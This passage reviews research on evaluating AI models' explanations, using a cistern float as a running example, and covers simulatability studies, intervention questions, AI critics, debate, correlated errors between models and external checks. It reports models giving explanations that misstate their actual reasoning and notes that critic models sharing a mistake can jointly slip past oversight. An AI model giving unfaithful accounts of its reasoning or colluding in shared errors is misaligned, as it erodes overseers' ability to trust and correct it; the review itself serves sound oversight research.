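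Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. People judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers dropped questions without an implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. GPT-4 scored between 81% and 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case it explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then said pork belly is not hard to find there.

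People's plausibility ratings for explanations had almost no correlation with the explanations' precision (0.01). This suggests that training models to write explanations people like would not make the explanations better guides to the model. But the true correlation may be higher, because each explanation's precision was estimated from only about six usable questions out of ten. With six questions, the standard error for an explanation whose true precision is 80% is 16 points, while the four systems' average precision differed by only 7 points.

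A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would predict the model with no explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions per round. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from seeing the questions a second time, but the explanations seem to have made people much more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate.

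Results look better when other models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

(*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ their accuracy with it. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, is a third of the possible improvement. Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped predictors slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so the explanations seem to contain some information about the particular model.

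However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Using language models as predictors saves money, but they can predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another program would label texts. The program was wrong about half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the right label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% with no explanations or examples, which means they often made the same mistakes as the program. In the cistern case, a predictor that knows about floats would expect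 the model to answer that a leaking float leaves the water running. If the model gave that answer, the correct prediction would appear to come from the false weight account.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used an AI predictor. It compared two explanations based on the same evidence, the sentence in a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. A stiff template that quoted the sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while a fluent rewriting raised it by about 2. The rewriting had to be one concise sentence, so it may have lost useful detail, but its fluency didn't make up for any loss.

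Developers can also train models to write explanations from which their answers can be predicted. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that this raised prediction accuracy by 35 points on questions containing a cue that might sway the model, but by only 2 points on questions changed in ordinary ways. The procedure is harder to use when the answer is a long text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that if an explanation says a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the event will appear, but not how it will be worded.

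### Asking about interventions

To find out whether a model understands cisterns, an evaluator has to compare its answers with what cisterns do. Questions about interventions are useful because a false account of how cisterns work often predicts the wrong result.

| Change to the cistern | What happens | What the weight account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds the float up when the cistern is nearly empty | The water stops at once | The water keeps coming in |
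| A solid steel ball replaces the hollow float | The water runs until it reaches the overflow, and keeps running | The water stops as usual |
| The arm works in reverse, so a falling float closes the valve | The cistern stays empty after a flush | The cistern refills as usual |

Some changes to the cistern don't distinguish the two accounts. In some cisterns, the mains pressure pushes the valve open with a force of, say, 6 newtons. If the arm multiplies the float's push by ten, the float needs to push up with 0.6 newtons, which requires displacing about 60 cubic centimetres of water. Doubling the pressure doubles that amount, so a float with a cross-section of 60 square centimetres would sit 1 cm deeper and the water would stop 1 cm higher. Asking about this change is a good test of whether a model can reason about forces, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model relies on the weight account,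 which also predicts a higher level.

Plumbing guides often suggest lifting the float, so a model could have memorized that answer, but they are less likely to discuss the reversed arm. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest defining a subject by a process that generates questions, which also makes it easy to produce unfamiliar ones. With six parts and four possible changes to each, there are 24 questions about a single change and 240 about changes to two parts at once. An evaluator can draw from these at random and reword them.

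Someone still has to work out the right answers. An evaluator who believes the weight account would mark the model's correct answer about the steel ball as wrong. Expertise therefore matters more for writing the questions than for marking the answers, and one expert's answer key can serve many evaluators. The questions also need to specify the valve design, because cistern valves differ.

Questions like these can reveal a model's lack of understanding. In Robertson and Wolff's tests with pulley diagrams, models did no better than chance when a useless system looked normal. But a model can also pass the test after giving a bad explanation. Current models would probably answer all three questions in the table correctly, and one that had just given the weight account might too. The evaluator should then conclude that the model knows how the float works, but still reject the account, because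 a reader who relied on it would get the answers wrong.

### Explaining the mechanism before reading

Before reading the model's account of how a cistern stops filling, an evaluator could also write their own. If they get as far as "and then the valve closes" and can't continue, they have found the step they need to check. Without that attempt, they might read about the weight of the water and feel they had known it all along.

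There seems to be no direct test of whether explaining a topic themselves helps people catch faulty explanations of it. The idea is inferred from experiments in which people rate their understanding lower after explaining something. Meyers and colleagues found that ratings also fall for topics people haven't explained, so explaining a zip might make an evaluator almost as cautious about cisterns as explaining a cistern would. Caution might also make evaluators stricter about all explanations without helping them tell sound ones from faulty ones.

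The closest evidence comes from decisions made with AI advice. *Better Together?* (2024) describes an experiment that tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI system. One was to show the AI's decision only after people had made their own prediction. These measures improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people found the interface less pleasant. Making a prediction takes less knowledge than explaining a mechanism, so the benefit might differ for explanations.

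*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests giving learners tasks after an explanation to show them what they haven't understood. Evaluators could likewise put the model's account away and try to reconstruct it from memory. This test would expose a vague account, because it has no mechanism to reconstruct. It wouldn't expose the weight account, which is easy to remember.

Asking evaluators to explain the mechanism before they read the model's explanation has a similar weakness. An evaluator who already thinks that the water's weight closes the valve will write that down, read the same claim in the model's explanation and become more confident. A proper experiment would have one group explain the mechanism, another explain something unrelated and a third explain nothing, then compare how well each group distinguished sound explanations from faulty ones.

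### Getting help from other AI systems

A second model can write a critique of the first model's explanation. For the cistern, a useful critique would be that the weight account gives the float no role. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *ExCritique* (2026), people found more problematic examples with a visual tool for examining AI explanations and their quality scores than with a simpler tool. But critics can also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. An evaluator who knows little about the subject then has to judge both the explanation and the critique.

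In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the false answer about half the time.

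Two other trials gave people help with checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites documents in debt cases, where a reviewer checks whether a court can rule against someone who hasn't responded.

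| Trial | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Assistant with citations | About 88% | About 94% |

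Judges in Carro and colleagues' debate gained 16 points, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing after the debate would have gained them 9 points on average. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and with a group that small, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The false statements may really have been more tempting than the true ones, in which case the debate did correct a bias.

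Rahman and colleagues had larger samples, with 448 sessions for each kind of help. When a single adviser argued against judges who had started with the right answer, about half of them switched to the wrong one. All the judges in both debate trials had committed to an answer before reading any arguments, so a prior commitment doesn't reliably protect people from a persuasive adviser.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is an unusually bad one, though. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, and people react to it in the same way, their accuracy should be

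0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This passes the debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. People with an adviser that was right 90% of the time would therefore do better without a debate. Debate seems most useful when the adviser is unreliable, or when nobody knows how reliable it is.

Jain and colleagues found no benefit from debate, although their debates had only one round and judges couldn't ask questions. They studied 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about and judged less accurately than people did. Showing people its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. (These figures imply that unaided accuracy was closer to 67% than to the 69.3% in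 the table, so the overall gain may be slightly larger.) In a similar experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Once Jain and colleagues' raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

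None of these trials tested explanations of mechanisms. Quotations work well for a factual claim because one sentence in a reliable source can settle it. For the cistern, a quotation from a plumbing manual would show whether the float closes the valve, but an evaluator would have to read more carefully to find a missing step. Small faults may be the hardest to catch, even with help. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that the accuracy of people using AI to report illegal online content fell most when the AI's suggestion was wrong but close to correct.

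### When the helper makes the same mistake

A critic that also believes the weight account will approve it, and the evaluator may then take the agreement as confirmation. Suppose each of two models misses a faulty explanation with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. Both will miss it with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each miss 10% of cases and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 3.7%, so adding a second model helps much less than it seems to.

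Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that their mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. The evidence is mixed on whether using a critic from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much overlap between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

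*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) catches some shared errors by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both "the cistern stops filling if the float leaks" and "the cistern doesn't stop filling if the float leaks" must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and an evaluator can find it without knowing how a cistern works. But two models that consistently believe the weight account would pass this test.

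### Checks that bypass judgement

The quickest way to test the claim that the water's weight closes the valve is to flush the toilet, lift the lid and hold the float up. The water stops flowing in while the cistern is nearly empty, so its weight can't be closing the valve. Having the device at hand helps people who know little about it, much as a real bicycle helped Lawson's non-experts.

The evaluator still has to choose a test that the false account would fail. Watching the cistern fill normally would seem to confirm the weight account, because the water stops when it should. Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment had the same problem, since a program can run faster for a reason other than the one the model gives. Only checking why something works tests the explanation, and that is harder than checking whether it works.

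Running code is a weaker check for explanations of physical devices. A programmer could simulate a cistern whose valve closes under the weight of the water, and the simulated water would stop at a sensible height. The simulation would show that such a cistern could work, but not that real ones work that way. A proof checker such as Lean has the same limit, because it doesn't check whether the premises are true. These checks work best when the explanation is about a program or a theorem.

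Evaluators can't test some explanations by direct experiment, for practical or ethical reasons. Doctors can't give a patient a disease to test an account of its symptoms, and nobody can build a second atmosphere to test an explanation of the climate. Evaluators can still compare predictions with what happens, and Chacón Sartori notes that people come to trust climate models this way. This takes longer than a direct experiment, and other causes may affect the result.

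External checks also can't test a model's explanations of its own reasoning, since lifting the lid of a toilet tank doesn't show how the model arrived at its account of the tank. Nor can a physical test refute an account that is too vague to predict anything. If a model's explanation is only that "the float regulates the inflow", the evaluator first has to ask how, and what would happen if the float were missing.

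### Cost, evidence and expertise

| Procedure | Cost | Evidence that it helps | Expertise the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's answers | Several questions for each explanation, cheaper with AI predictors | Many experiments, but little gain for people in the small human study | Careful reading, and little knowledge of the subject |
| Intervention questions | An expert's time to write the questions, which others can reuse | Exposes errors in models, with less known about how well evaluators use it | High for writing the answer key, low for marking |
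| Explaining first | A few minutes for each topic | An inference from psychology | Enough to notice where one gets stuck |
| AI critique, debate or quotations | Low for each explanation | Several trials with people, mostly on factual claims, with mixed results | Enough to weigh the arguments or read the sources |
| External checks | From a minute to impossible | The strongest, when the test separates rival accounts | Knowing which test to run, and sometimes how to run it safely |

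Some of these procedures can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, an evaluator may not think of holding up the float, but an AI critic could suggest it. If the critic is wrong about cisterns, the evaluator will find out by seeing whether the water stops. Asking a critic for a test is therefore safer than asking it for a verdict, because the test's result doesn't depend on whether the critic shares the first model's mistake.
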